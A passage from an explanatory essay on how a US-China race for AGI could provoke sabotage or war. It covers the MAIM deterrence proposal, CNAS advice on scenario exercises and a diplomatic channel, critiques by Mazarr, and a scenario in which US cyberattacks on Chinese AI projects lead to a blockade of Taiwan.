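If Chinese developers matched or overtook American ones, Beijing would have less reason to attack out of despair, but Washington might consider stopping the Chinese developers. Burdette and Demelash found that a country is more likely to attack to protect its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. If an American company reached AGI first, the United States would have the monopoly to protect.

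Some American officials talk as though a Chinese lead would be intolerable. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick quote a former adviser to President Biden who would not want to live in a world where China had AGI and the United States didn't. They also quote Trump's AI adviser David Sacks (not the Taiwan analyst of the same name), who said that neither country can risk the other gaining a decisive advantage. If Chinese leaders reason the same way, whichever country is behind has a motive to sabotage the other.

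CNAS recommends that Washington use a scenario exercise to study when and how it might act against a Chinese AGI project. Such an exercise isn't a plan to attack, and officials might learn from it how poor their options are. CNAS warns that AGI might not arrive at a single, observable moment, so Washington might not know whether China was close or had already succeeded. It therefore also recommends better ways to track progress and a diplomatic channel with China that covers AGI. Without that channel, if Beijing learned of the exercise, it could easily mistake it for preparation to attack.

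The best-known proposal for intervention is "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put forward in 2025. They expect countries to sabotage any rival that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, first covertly, for example with cyberattacks on training runs, and then, if necessary, by physically damaging data centres. They think the threat of sabotage would deter such attempts, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters nuclear attacks.

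Mazarr objects that neither country could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify a war. He thinks the two governments would watch each other with near paranoia, and that either could mistake an ordinary advance for the decisive one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also doubts that China or the United States would go to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research, but doesn't rule it out if the alternative were a decisive defeat.

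The United States is more likely to sabotage China's AI projects covertly than to launch air strikes on them, and Taiwan would be an obvious place for China to retaliate. The post on Taiwan war timelines mentions a forecasting scenario in which American cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects lead Beijing to blockade the island. A blockade would hurt American AI developers without an attack on American soil, and Beijing could present it as part of a dispute that long predates AI. China's success in AI could therefore lead to an attack on Taiwan.
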